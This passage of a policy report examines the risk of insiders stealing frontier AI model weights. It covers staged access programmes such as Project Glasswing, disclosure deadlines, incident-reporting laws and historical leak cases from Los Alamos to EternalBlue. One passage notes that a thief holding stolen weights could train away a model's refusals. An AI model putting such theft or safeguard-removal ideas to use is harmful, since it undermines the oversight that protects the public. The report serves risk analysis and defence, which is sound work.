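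In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nobody had patched the flaws and that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about Mythos, the partners' head start was smaller than it seemed, because attackers could have found the same flaws with models already on sale.

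For serious flaws that it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will give developers 30 days instead of 90 before it makes the flaw public, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. The company reasons that another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, will reach the same 30-day limit in January 2028. A shorter deadline presses developers to write patches sooner, but it doesn't help a hospital install them. Anthropic will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch appears, when most organisations would not yet have installed it, based on the Moody's figures.

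OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to ordinary customers in September 2026 but made the public version refuse advanced cyber requests. It had classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber abilities, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). A small group of testers got the full abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and OpenAI planned to admit more defenders through a programme called Daybreak. Outsiders can't judge how much preparation time this gains without public counts of what those testers find and fix. An insider who took Astra's weights could train away the refusals.

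Both companies decide which organisations get access as defenders. Glasswing had about 200 member organisations after its June expansion, while Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said "millions" of organisations would need to adapt. The European Union's cybersecurity agency was reportedly still negotiating its access that month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*. In IT Brew's *Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University doubted how much organisations with fewer resources would benefit, and asked whether AI companies should be the ones to set the terms of such partnerships.

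In October Anthropic replaced the invitation list with three levels of access. Security teams, infrastructure operators and open-source maintainers can apply for the lowest. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member of the highest, which covers tests on power grids and flight systems. A grid operator in another country may therefore need US government approval to test its own equipment with the best tools.

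### Each partner adds insiders

Every partner also adds staff who could cause a leak. In the earlier illustration, 40 partner organisations had a 63% chance of at least one leak per year. On the same assumptions, the roughly 200 in Glasswing would have a chance of over 99%. The reported Mythos intrusion through a contractor shows that this is a practical concern.

Supporters of early partner access usually argue that partners cannot copy the model, so the laboratory can cut off anyone who misuses it. Anthropic also has stricter requirements for members who want fewer restrictions. Those at the middle level need company verification, phishing-resistant logins and controlled credentials, according to Punto Informatico. If access leaks, an outsider gets days or weeks with the model, while 200 organisations gain months to prepare. On those terms, early access looks worthwhile if the partners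 use that time.

The reply is weaker for the flaws the partners discover, because a list of unpatched flaws is a small file that works without the model, and no laboratory can switch it off. Anthropic and the maintainers who receive its reports know of thousands of such flaws between them, and an insider at any of these organisations could sell some. Something similar happened when outsiders obtained EternalBlue, an attack tool built on a flaw that an American intelligence agency had kept to itself. The risk lasts until developers patch the flaws, so a programme that finds flaws faster than they can fix them creates a growing list that someone could steal.

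### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, gave the name "adaptation buffer" to the limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can still build defences. Staged access is meant to make use of this period.

She first points out that training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. So a government that wanted to keep a given hacking ability away from criminals for good would have to control a few large data centres at first and eventually ordinary computers. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective each year. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that nuclear weapons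 are easier to control because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and even so, controlling them has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

Toner accepts temporary limits on access as one way to lengthen the buffer. The other is to forecast a dangerous ability earlier, for example by testing whether a model helps novices with biological weapons. Governments and companies would use the time to train staff at power and water companies, build new AI tools into common security software and plan how to recover from a large attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a related case for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, as a complement to controlling its spread.

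Toner herself points out that the buffer might be too short if several threats arrive at once, or if somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Glasswing provides a rough check. For building complete exploits, the public buffer lasted at most 175 days, from the announcement of Mythos until Anthropic's researchers reported the same ability in GLM-5.3. That is enough time for about two rounds of patching at the median speed that Moody's measured, but much too short to replace a hospital's old equipment. For biological defences, a buffer of that length would be about half the time that the first Covid-19 vaccine took.

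Defenders may already have no time left to prepare for less advanced attacks. A writer for Lawfare described a low-skilled attacker who relied on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and argued that the attacker could now run Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on his own computer. But in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert disputes the claim that an open-weight equivalent of Mythos would arrive before defences were ready. He thinks this fear leads people to respond to many unknowns with one broad policy against open models, which could itself weaken security.

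An adaptation buffer is meant to give defenders time with a capability before criminals get it, but a malicious insider can have it on the first day. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) says that the success of society's defences depends on the time between a laboratory's disclosure of a capability to governments and its spread to malicious users, and lists theft as one way it could spread. If the theft comes before the disclosure, that time is zero or negative. The paper also warns that leaked systems can continue to improve.

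The idea still holds in a weaker form, because work finished before a theft helps defenders whoever the thief is. Some of the most useful work doesn't depend on knowing what the stolen model can do. Anthropic recommends that organisations tighten the default settings on their networks, require a second proof of identity at login and keep full logs, since these measures help even when a patch comes late. An organisation that takes these steps now shortens P even for an attack that nobody has forecast.

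### What governments and the public would know

Anthropic's staff used its Mythos model for 42 days before the company announced it. During that time, outside organizations such as hospitals could not have known they had anything to prepare for. If an insider had taken a copy on the first day, most of the warning would have had to come from Anthropic.

Three sets of rules give governments some information about models that companies use internally. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are substantially identical in text, according to Delaney and colleagues. Both require developers of the most capable models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using those models internally. Developers must also report on these risks every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". On a quarterly schedule, a restricted period as long as Mythos's could begin and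 end between two reports. The EU's code of practice requires companies that have signed it to tell the European AI Office how they use a model and what security they have.

Separate incident-reporting rules would apply to a theft, and what they require laboratories to report matters more than how soon. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, lists unauthorised access to weights and their removal among its "critical safety incidents", but only if death or bodily injury results. That clause therefore does not appear to require a laboratory to report a stolen copy it discovers before anyone is hurt. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, probably has the same gap because its final text follows California's closely. The EU code treats the removal of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach in its own right.

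| Rules | Must a laboratory report stolen weights if nobody has been hurt? | Deadline for a reportable incident |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Apparently not | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably not | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice, for companies that signed it | Yes | 5 days for stolen weights, and 2 to 15 days for other serious incidents |

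In the example at the start of this section, the laboratory found the theft on day 17. It would have to tell the AI Office by day 22 under the EU code, but under SB 53 it could wait until an attack injured somebody. If that happened on day 30 and the 24-hour limit applied, the report would be due on day 31, two weeks after the discovery. If defenders heard nothing until then, they would be unprotected for 91 days instead of 77.

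These triggers also cover only weights, so an insider who records meetings or memorises a training method does not set them off, even if a rival state later builds a dangerous model with his help. Other laws, including those on trade secrets, may apply, but they mainly serve to punish the thief or recover damages.

The rules depend on laboratories noticing thefts and describing them honestly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information check companies' claims, and that they examine internal use and information security as well as products on sale. An auditor could find out whether a laboratory would notice if a copy of its model were stolen. Audits are not yet feasible at the paper's two highest levels of assurance, including the level at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.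 Another article in Lawfare similarly argues that if government reviews of new models concentrate on public release, officials may miss dangers from models that companies use only internally.

A report to a government may also not reach the people at risk. Under SB 53, incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has to decide whether to alert anyone else. Officials may hesitate because a public announcement would tell the thieves that the laboratory has found them out, and they may attack sooner. If a warning on day 17 made the thieves in the example strike on day 20 instead of day 30, the unprotected period would grow from 77 days to 87. But if officials kept quiet until day 60, defenders would be unprotected for 120 days. Officials could reduce the danger by first warning the organisations that are slowest to patch, in confidence, though insiders there could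 leak the warning.

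## Earlier cases of restricted technology getting out

No insider is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model, so nobody can check the estimates in the last two sections against a real case. This section instead covers five cases in which a government tried to restrict another technology and it got out anyway. Each case now has years of records about who used the technology and how quickly others responded. They are not all insider thefts. The creator of the encryption program PGP gave away his own work, and nobody has publicly established who took EternalBlue, an American hacking tool.

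### Two physicists at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, employed a little over 125,000 people at its peak and about 500,000 in total, according to Ord (2022). *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* puts the share who spied for the Soviet Union at less than 0.1%. Two of the spies were physicists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis. Theodore Hall graduated from Harvard at 18, and at 19 he approached a Soviet representative in New York because he feared that other countries would use the weapon to blackmail the Soviet Union.

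Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages. Fuchs and Hall each supplied the design of the plutonium bomb. Having two sources was valuable because Soviet officials worried that the FBI had planted false plans, and the project's leaders had reason to think they would be killed if the test failed. The first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949, came four years and six weeks after the first American one. The bomb was a replica of the Nagasaki weapon (Fortune, 2023).

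How much time the spies saved is uncertain. The historian David Holloway, quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without them by 1951 or 1952, two to three years later than it did. Ord gives one to two years as a common estimate. Georgy Flerov, a physicist in the Soviet project, thought the spies saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). Another historian, Michael Gordin, questions whether they saved any time at all, because Soviet scientists checked everything so laboriously, though he grants that the spies "saved much uncertainty". *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies that checking a finished design should be easier than inventing one, which seems right. A saving of one to three years would mean that the Soviet project took four years from the first American test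 instead of five to seven, or roughly 20% to 40% less time.

Most of the remaining work was industrial. The United States spent $1.83 billion on its programme, about 80% of it on Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that made the nuclear material, and only 4% on Los Alamos. Stolen documents could not supply the plutonium, and Flerov said that Russians had to build the reactors and make it themselves.

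By the end of the war the United States and Britain also controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore. The spies partly defeated this measure by stealing the design for a plutonium bomb, because the Soviet Union's own ore was poor but good enough for making plutonium. A leaked method can therefore weaken controls on materials. Similarly, a stolen technique that makes AI training cheaper could weaken American restrictions on advanced chips.

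The Americans also revealed some information by trying to hide it. In 1940 Soviet scientists realised that the United States must be working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists had disappeared from the journals. In August 1945 the US government published an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, which left out certain details. The first edition accidentally included a sentence about one of them, a problem that can stall a reactor, and the editors removed it from the second. Ord writes that Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence and learned from the deletion that the problem was important. An AI laboratory that suddenly stops publishing on one technique may similarly hint to its rivals that the technique is important.

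American officials had almost no warning. General Leslie Groves's security staff tapped phones and read letters but caught no spies at Los Alamos, according to *Why spy?* by Wellerstein (2015), a historian of nuclear secrecy. Investigators identified Fuchs only in August 1949, the month of the Soviet test, according to a memo by the US military's codebreakers, who had recovered Soviet messages from 1944 (AFSA, 1950). The test came years earlier than Americans had predicted (The Nation). A British court sentenced Fuchs to 14 years in prison, and he served nine (*Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, Smithsonian Magazine). Hall did not confess, and the US government let him go because it did not want to reveal that it could read Soviet messages.

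Even a saving of a year or two on the Soviet bomb may have changed history. In 1948, Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of South Korea because he feared American intervention. He agreed in 1950, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that this was partly because he now expected his own bomb to deter the Americans. Historians cannot know whether he would have agreed without it, but the argument shows why a small head start can matter more to a state than to a criminal group.

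### A. Q. Khan's centrifuges

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering company in May 1972. The company was a subcontractor for Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium in fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. Within a week Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo, according to Laufer's *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005). He had no official clearance for the plant, but his employers let him visit many times.

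In September 1974 Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. Later that year the plant asked him to translate the designs of two advanced German centrifuges into Dutch, which gave him 16 days of unsupervised access to them. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. Laufer considers Khan's knowledge of the suppliers more important than the designs for what he did next.

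Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, a little over two years after Khan's return, and had enough for a weapon by the mid-1980s. Building the centrifuges was the hard part. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* explains that a rotor has to stay intact at more than 100,000 revolutions a minute, which is at the limits of modern engineering. Khan had worked on centrifuge parts for over three years, so he brought experience as well as documents. Even so, David Albright, a former weapons inspector, said the first design was never very good.

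RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* describes how Khan later turned the network that bought parts for Pakistan into one that sold them for profit. In the mid-1980s he reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Iran began receiving centrifuge parts in about 1989, and Libya in 1997. Khan reportedly made more than $100 million from Libya alone.

Khan's network supplied Libya with centrifuges and plans for a weapon, but Libya never built a bomb. It received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more, then ordered parts for 10,000 of a better model, about a million pieces in all. It gave up its programme in December 2003, two months after the authorities intercepted a ship carrying parts for 1,000 centrifuges. Libya had money and blueprints but too few trained engineers, and it had made little progress in six years.

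In Khan's case the defenders had early warning. Dutch intelligence began watching him soon after he took the job, because he was asking about technical matters outside his own work. In the late 1970s and early 1980s American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him, so that they could keep watching him. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the conviction because he had not received a proper summons. Western intelligence services then apparently missed his change from buyer to seller. In the terms of the last section, H was short, but that helps only if somebody acts on the warning.

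### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was a tool for breaking into computers through a flaw in Windows. Security researchers attribute it to the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the public does not know how many people there could have copied it. In January 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published screenshots of a collection of hacking tools that included EternalBlue. The group said the collection dated from 2013, so somebody may have held the tools for years before showing them.

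Microsoft cancelled its regular February updates and released a patch for the flaw on 14 March. Russo suggests, by inference, that the screenshots had prompted the tool's owners to act. Fortune (2017) reported an unconfirmed claim that the NSA had warned Microsoft.

The Shadow Brokers published the tool itself on 14 April. Four weeks later, on 12 May, criminals used it in WannaCry, a piece of ransomware (software that locks people's files and demands payment). WannaCry infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries, according to Virus Bulletin's *EternalBlue* (2018). NotPetya spread in the same way in June, according to the security company SentinelOne. Neither attack required rare materials.

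Defenders had the patch for 59 days before WannaCry, which would have been too short for most of the organisations in the Moody's data. Microsoft's notice also gave them little reason to hurry because, as Ullrich (2017) pointed out in *ETERNALBLUE*, it listed the flaws as not used in any attack. After the leak, his organisation kept its public internet threat level at green because a patch was available. When WannaCry spread four weeks later, many people had still not installed it.

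Public evidence doesn't settle whether an employee or contractor leaked EternalBlue or outsiders broke into a computer that held it. In a similar case, WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the CIA's hacking tools in March 2017 under the name Vault 7, and in 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, of leaking them. Vault 7 supports premise 2, that some insiders are willing and able to take such things. EternalBlue doesn't count for or against that premise, but it is good evidence of how fast a dangerous file can do harm after publication.

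### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and to media offices. At least 22 people fell ill and five died. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland had kept since the 1980s and shared with other laboratories.

The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the institute, had sent the letters alone. He died in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. The department traced the spores to a flask that he had created and maintained, and said it had ruled out everyone else with access. It listed as one possible motive that his life's work would probably fail unless something unexpected happened. If the department is right, the attacker's job was to defend others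 against the disease. That possibility matters for staged access, which also gives defenders dangerous capabilities.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the evidence and were less certain. Their report, the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, and that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. It also found no scientific basis for estimating the skill needed to prepare them, and said the work could have taken anywhere from a few days to several months. The panel disputed the FBI's claim that only Ivins had the necessary knowledge, according to KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011). The panel did not judge his guilt. In reply, the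 Justice Department published an FBI statement that the outcome had rested on the whole investigation, not just the science.

Nobody warned the victims. The first letters were postmarked 18 September, and doctors recognised the first case on 3 October. Within a week, the attacker sent more letters, postmarked 9 October. But treatment was available, and 10,000 people who might have been exposed took antibiotics. Decontamination kept one large postal centre in Washington closed for 26 months and another in New Jersey closed until March 2005.

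Investigators did not identify the flask until 2007. They looked at more than 1,000 possible suspects, and in 2002 the public learned that they were interested in Steven Hatfill, who had once worked at the same institute. The genetic evidence later cleared him, because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask. A laboratory that discovers a theft could also suspect the wrong employee, especially if its records do not show exactly who had access to what.

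### PGP

In June 1991, Philip Zimmermann gave his email encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), to a couple of friends, and one of them put it on the internet the next day. At the time, the US restricted the export of strong encryption under the same act as weapons. Simple Programmer's *History of the Internet* quotes Zimmermann as saying that he had asked for the posting to be marked "US only" and didn't know that the label had almost no effect on where it went.

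Others could use the program almost at once because it ran on ordinary computers and required no rare materials or unwritten skills. Volunteers soon improved it, and in September 1992 they and Zimmermann released a second version in ten foreign languages, as Zimmermann (2021) recalled.

The government responded slowly. US Customs investigated Zimmermann for three years, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging anyone, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*. The investigation had made PGP more popular, and by then it was the worldwide standard for encrypting email, according to *Zimmermann's Senate testimony* (1996). The government later rewrote its export rules, once it was obvious that software "couldn't be contained like rocket motors", according to the Internet Hall of Fame.

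The spread of PGP seems to have done more good than harm, because it let ordinary people keep their messages private. However, much of the praise comes from Zimmermann, who had turned the program into a business. PGP also helps criminals hide their messages, and police and intelligence agencies had no time to prepare for losing some of their ability to read them. Anyone could copy PGP or EternalBlue for free, but the two are very different because someone who encrypts his own email doesn't force his neighbours to defend themselves.

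### What separates weeks from years

The table compares the five cases. The times to use are measured from different events because the date of the original theft is unknown for EternalBlue and disputed or irrelevant for some of the others.

| Case | Cost of copying | Need for rare materials | Need for unwritten skill | Time to use by others | Time to defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb design | Low | High: plutonium | High | About 4 years from the first US test | No full defence, only deterrence |
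| Khan's centrifuge designs | Low | High: uranium and precision parts | High | Over 2 years to enrich uranium, about 10 to have enough for a bomb | Decades: the network was still shipping parts in 2003 |
| EternalBlue | Almost nothing | None | Low after publication | 4 weeks from publication | Patch ready a month before publication, but many had not installed it 59 days later |
| Anthrax spores | Low for a trained person | A sample of the strain | Some, but experts dispute how much | Unknown: days to months of preparation | Antibiotics available at once, over 3 years to reopen the last postal centre |
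| PGP | Almost nothing | None | Low | Almost at once | Little for the public to defend against |

Copying took little effort in every case, so it does not explain why some recipients were faster than others. Their speed depended on how much they had to add to what they copied. The attackers behind WannaCry had to add very little, while the Soviet Union had to supply reactors and a large workforce of scientists. Libya failed because it could not add enough.

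Stolen weights most resemble EternalBlue. Both are files that a thief can copy without the owner losing anything, and both work for whoever holds them. Running a stolen model requires a suitable server, but a thief can rent or buy one, whereas nobody could rent a plutonium reactor in 1946. Stolen weights could also be used in secret first and published later, as EternalBlue was.

Defending against a stolen model would probably be harder than defending against EternalBlue. The NSA knew which flaw its tool used, so one patch could make the tool nearly useless. A laboratory that loses a model cannot list every flaw the model might find, and after one is patched, the model can still look for others. But the laboratory still has its own copy, which it can use to search for flaws in advance, as Anthropic's partners did in Project Glasswing.

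The nuclear cases are a closer parallel to the theft of insights. Like a training technique, the bomb design was useful mainly to those who already had the people and equipment to apply it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* distinguishes between simple ideas, which spies can pass on easily, and an experienced researcher's judgement, which they mostly can't. If the leading laboratories owe their advantage to larger computers and better judgement, a stolen document will help a rival less. But an engineer who changes employer takes his judgement with him, as Khan did when he went home to run Pakistan's enrichment programme.

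Ord argues from the example of Los Alamos that if a country at war could not keep the design secret, a company in peacetime may find it much harder. The comparison is fair on security, since few companies could read their employees' letters as Los Alamos did, but less fair on motives. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that Soviet communism attracted educated people all over the world, and no government has a comparable following among AI researchers today. It also says that money will probably matter more in the private sector, partly because the penalties are lower. Linwei Ding, for example, was sentenced to just under a year, while Fuchs was sentenced to 14 years.

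The analogies are all limited because none of the five technologies could do many different jobs. A bomb design could not help a Libyan engineer understand why his centrifuge kept breaking. A capable model might explain the problem and suggest repairs. It could therefore supply some of the unwritten skill whose absence slowed people in the earlier cases, though not the uranium. It is unclear how much skill a model can supply in practice, and the amount will differ between writing software and working with dangerous materials.

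A stolen AI model also loses value faster than a stolen bomb design. The design that Fuchs stole would still have worked decades later, while a four-year-old language model would be nearly worthless to a company. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, and Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes how guesses about when it would end shaped American policy. Fuchs and Hall may have saved the Soviet Union years, whereas most thefts of an AI model would give others its abilities only months early.

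### Hibbard's objection

In *Open Source AI* (2008), Hibbard argued that nuclear and biological weapons are a poor precedent for keeping AI secret. He conceded that humanity had arguably benefited from secrecy about the details of these weapons, but he thought they differ from AI because they are useful only for killing. The elites who control them have good reasons not to use them, since a nuclear war would destroy the economy they depend on and cost them their legitimacy. An elite that used AI selfishly would lose neither and would become more powerful. It could also use AI to stop anyone else from developing AI, which is much harder to do with a bomb.

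Hibbard was arguing for open-source AI, and his main concern was what the legitimate owners would do. He makes a strong case that nuclear powers' not using their weapons since 1945 is little evidence about whether the holders of a powerful AI would leave it unused. A thief who could make money with it every day without anyone noticing would use it too. Hibbard's point also makes premise 2 more plausible, because something with many profitable uses will tempt more people than something that can only kill.

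Hibbard's objection is much weaker against the use of these cases here. How a secret gets out of a laboratory, and how long a recipient needs to make use of it, do not depend on whether the owner would be reluctant to use the technology. Fuchs's reports would have reached Moscow just as quickly if they had described a power station instead of a bomb. The technology behind the weapons is also more useful than Hibbard's argument suggests. Khan stole his designs from a civilian company that enriched uranium, and the Army's institute kept anthrax for research on defences. In both cases there were peaceful reasons to give people access, as there are with AI.

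Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She accepts many of the usual criticisms of the comparison, including that AI has uses across the whole economy and that digital work is hard to detect. But she argues that we can still learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. For example, the closest equivalent to controlling uranium is controlling advanced chips, which is harder because companies need them for thousands of harmless purposes.

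### Secrets that stayed secret

All five cases are in this section because restricted technology got out, so they can't show how often that happens. Suppose governments and companies keep 200 dangerous secrets and ten of them leak. A historian who collects leaks will find those ten and miss the other 190, because people rarely write about an engineer who had access to a centrifuge design and didn't copy it.

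Even the Manhattan Project kept most of its secrets from most of the people it wanted to keep out. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* summarises later work by Wellerstein, who thinks the project's security failed against the Soviet Union but broadly succeeded against Germany and Japan, and in hiding the project from American politicians and the public. Success is hard to prove, however. In an earlier piece, *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013), Wellerstein found almost no research on whether the secrecy had kept the Germans from learning about the project. He wrote that Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence that the secrecy worked, because German officials might have received reports about the American project and not believed them.

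As with thefts from AI companies, the record also leaves out leaks that nobody discovered, and some others were added very late. The public did not learn about Hall until 1995, and the full role of George Koval, an American engineer who spied for the Soviet Union, came out even later. The number of known leaks is therefore too low, while the share of failures among the cases people write about is too high. Nobody knows which of these opposing errors is larger.

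The times in the table are also biased because leaks that nobody used are easily forgotten. Before the United States tightened its secrecy, for example, American scientists openly published their discovery of neptunium, an element on the path to plutonium. Soviet scientists overlooked the paper for three years, until their spies' reports about plutonium led them to it. If historians could count every unused leak, the typical time between a leak and its use would probably look longer than it does in these five cases.

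## Whether openness or secrecy lowers the risk

All five technologies in the last section spread even though a government was trying to restrict them. Because of the risk of leaks, some writers on AI argue that a powerful system should be open to everyone, while others argue that its owners should guard it better. The best-known arguments for openness date from 2008 to 2016, before laboratories had models like today's, and each depends on an assumption that readers can now check.

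### The case for open design

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, worried more about who would own a superhuman AI than about who might steal it. Building one takes rare expertise and a lot of money, so a few engineers and the leaders of companies and governments will make decisions for everyone else. He compared them to elected officials and company directors, who act for other people but may serve themselves instead. Voters and shareholders guard against this by demanding to see what their representatives do. Because the stakes with AI are so high, he expected the temptation to be intense and wanted the public to see the AI's design.

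Hibbard also thought openness would help people find errors. Some researchers hoped to prove mathematically that an AI would always stay friendly to humans. Hibbard doubted they could, because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, where nobody can prove what it will achieve. Without a proof, he thought the best safeguard was to let as many intelligent people as possible examine the design for flaws. Even if somebody found a proof, it might contain mistakes that other readers would catch.

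He admitted that malicious or incompetent people could use an open design to build harmful AIs, but argued that competent people with good intentions would build better ones and use them to stop the others. He expected democratic governments to lead this effort because they had the most technological resources of any institution, as long as a broad public movement pushed them to do it. As evidence that open projects bring out the best in people, he cited three visualisation programs he had published, starting in 1989, which caused none of the trouble he had feared. He called this evidence anecdotal, and there is very little that criminals could misuse in a program for drawing three-dimensional images.

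Hibbard expected AI to improve gradually until it reached human level, while voice assistants and household robots got the public used to it. After that, he thought, years or even decades might pass before it became vastly more intelligent than people. In his view, democracies would need that time to debate the subject, change their laws and win the race with an open design.

### How much time politics has

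He was right about the early part. Millions of people talk to AI systems, California and New York have passed laws on the most capable models, and open-weight models have become a national political issue in the United States.

But AI is advancing quickly compared with the pace of legislation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete on their own had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, its estimate had been eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, though AISI isn't sure whether they mark the start of a faster trend. Over a two-year term in the US House of Representatives, the length of tasks would grow eightfold if it doubled every eight months, and about 34-fold if it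 doubled every 4.7 months. These figures come from one narrow set of tests, but hacking is the ability that matters most for many of the attacks this report has discussed.

Hibbard expected a long delay after human-level AI because a brain has to learn from experience. That may hold for the first model of its kind, but a thief who copies its weights doesn't have to wait.

His assumption about who would lead is now only partly true. The strongest closed models are American, but Chinese companies dominate open-weight AI, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Companies build the leading models in both countries, so a democratic government that wanted to win the race with an open design would first have to obtain one of those models or pay for the computers and staff to build its own.

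The argument about errors has held up better, although weights are harder to inspect than the design he had in mind, because nobody can find a flaw by reading a trillion numbers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that outsiders can still learn a lot by testing the weights, and can check a developer's claims, look for biases, and study a model's inner workings in ways that a customer's access does not allow. The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the company also known as Zhipu. It acknowledges that most open-weight models come without their training data and code, so outsiders can't reproduce the training.

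Errors are harder to correct in an open-weight model, because each user decides whether to install a new version, while the developer of a closed model can update it for every customer at once. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argues that the success of open-source software is therefore a poor guide to AI. A model's weaknesses take a lot of work to find and are often hard to fix, and someone who uses the model to do harm has no reason to install a safer version.

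### Why closed groups fail

Goertzel and Pitt made more modest claims. They called their preference for openness intuitive, acknowledged arguments on the other side, and concluded that neither approach was a panacea. They distrusted any small group that claimed to know what was best for everyone. Outsiders can subvert such a group's leaders or take its AI by force, or a member can defect. The cases in this report, from Los Alamos to Google, strongly support at least the concern about defection.

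Goertzel and Pitt's argument also needs open release to be reasonably safe. They noted that plenty of dangerous knowledge was already public in 2012, yet the many terrorist groups that existed had made little use of it. They thought this was because people who join such groups are seldom able to turn published science into a working system. They admitted that nobody could say how strong this effect was.

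Their reassurance depends on malicious people continuing to lack skill, and AI models can now provide some of that skill. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models outperform experts with doctorates on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, on writing laboratory protocols and on working out why an experiment went wrong. Someone whose culture died can ask a model why, instead of having to work it out alone from a microbiology textbook. In hacking, models progressed from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to their first expert-level tasks in 2025.

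This doesn't fully remove the obstacle. Explaining a failed experiment is easier than repeating it successfully by hand, and a group still has to want to use the technology. Tse and colleagues add that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes costly computers and technical knowledge, so they expect most of the added misuse risk at the frontier to come from well-resourced groups. A small terrorist cell may therefore gain little from the newest open-weight models at first.

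### Secret projects elsewhere

Pistono and Yampolskiy argued that a group that wants to build a harmful AI would find closed development ideal, because no outsider would screen its work, and trade secret, patent and copyright law would protect it. They also cited Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography that a system should remain secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key.

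They then conceded that open code might let people with little technical skill turn a safe AI into a harmful one, and wrote that the solution was unclear. They noted that more people have historically tried to fix software than to abuse it, but that criminals often find new flaws.

Openness can expose a secret project only if it applies to that project. An honest laboratory that publishes its own code reveals nothing about a malicious group elsewhere and may give that group a better starting point. Only a worldwide ban on closed software would expose the group, and Pistono and Yampolskiy thought such a ban extremely unlikely. Kerckhoffs' principle also gives limited support to their case for openness. It is a good reason for a laboratory to let outsiders examine how it protects its weights, but not a reason to publish the weights themselves.

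They compromised between openness and secrecy. They left out of their paper any non-obvious details that would help an attacker and could not be fixed quickly, and they asked other researchers to publish solutions before publishing problematic code.

### Bostrom's reply

The most thorough reply to the case for openness was *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He used "openness" to mean publishing code and scientific ideas as soon as practicable. He thought this was probably good for society in the near term, but he worried about the last stage of a race to build an AI far more intelligent than people. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and the leader's advantage shrinks.

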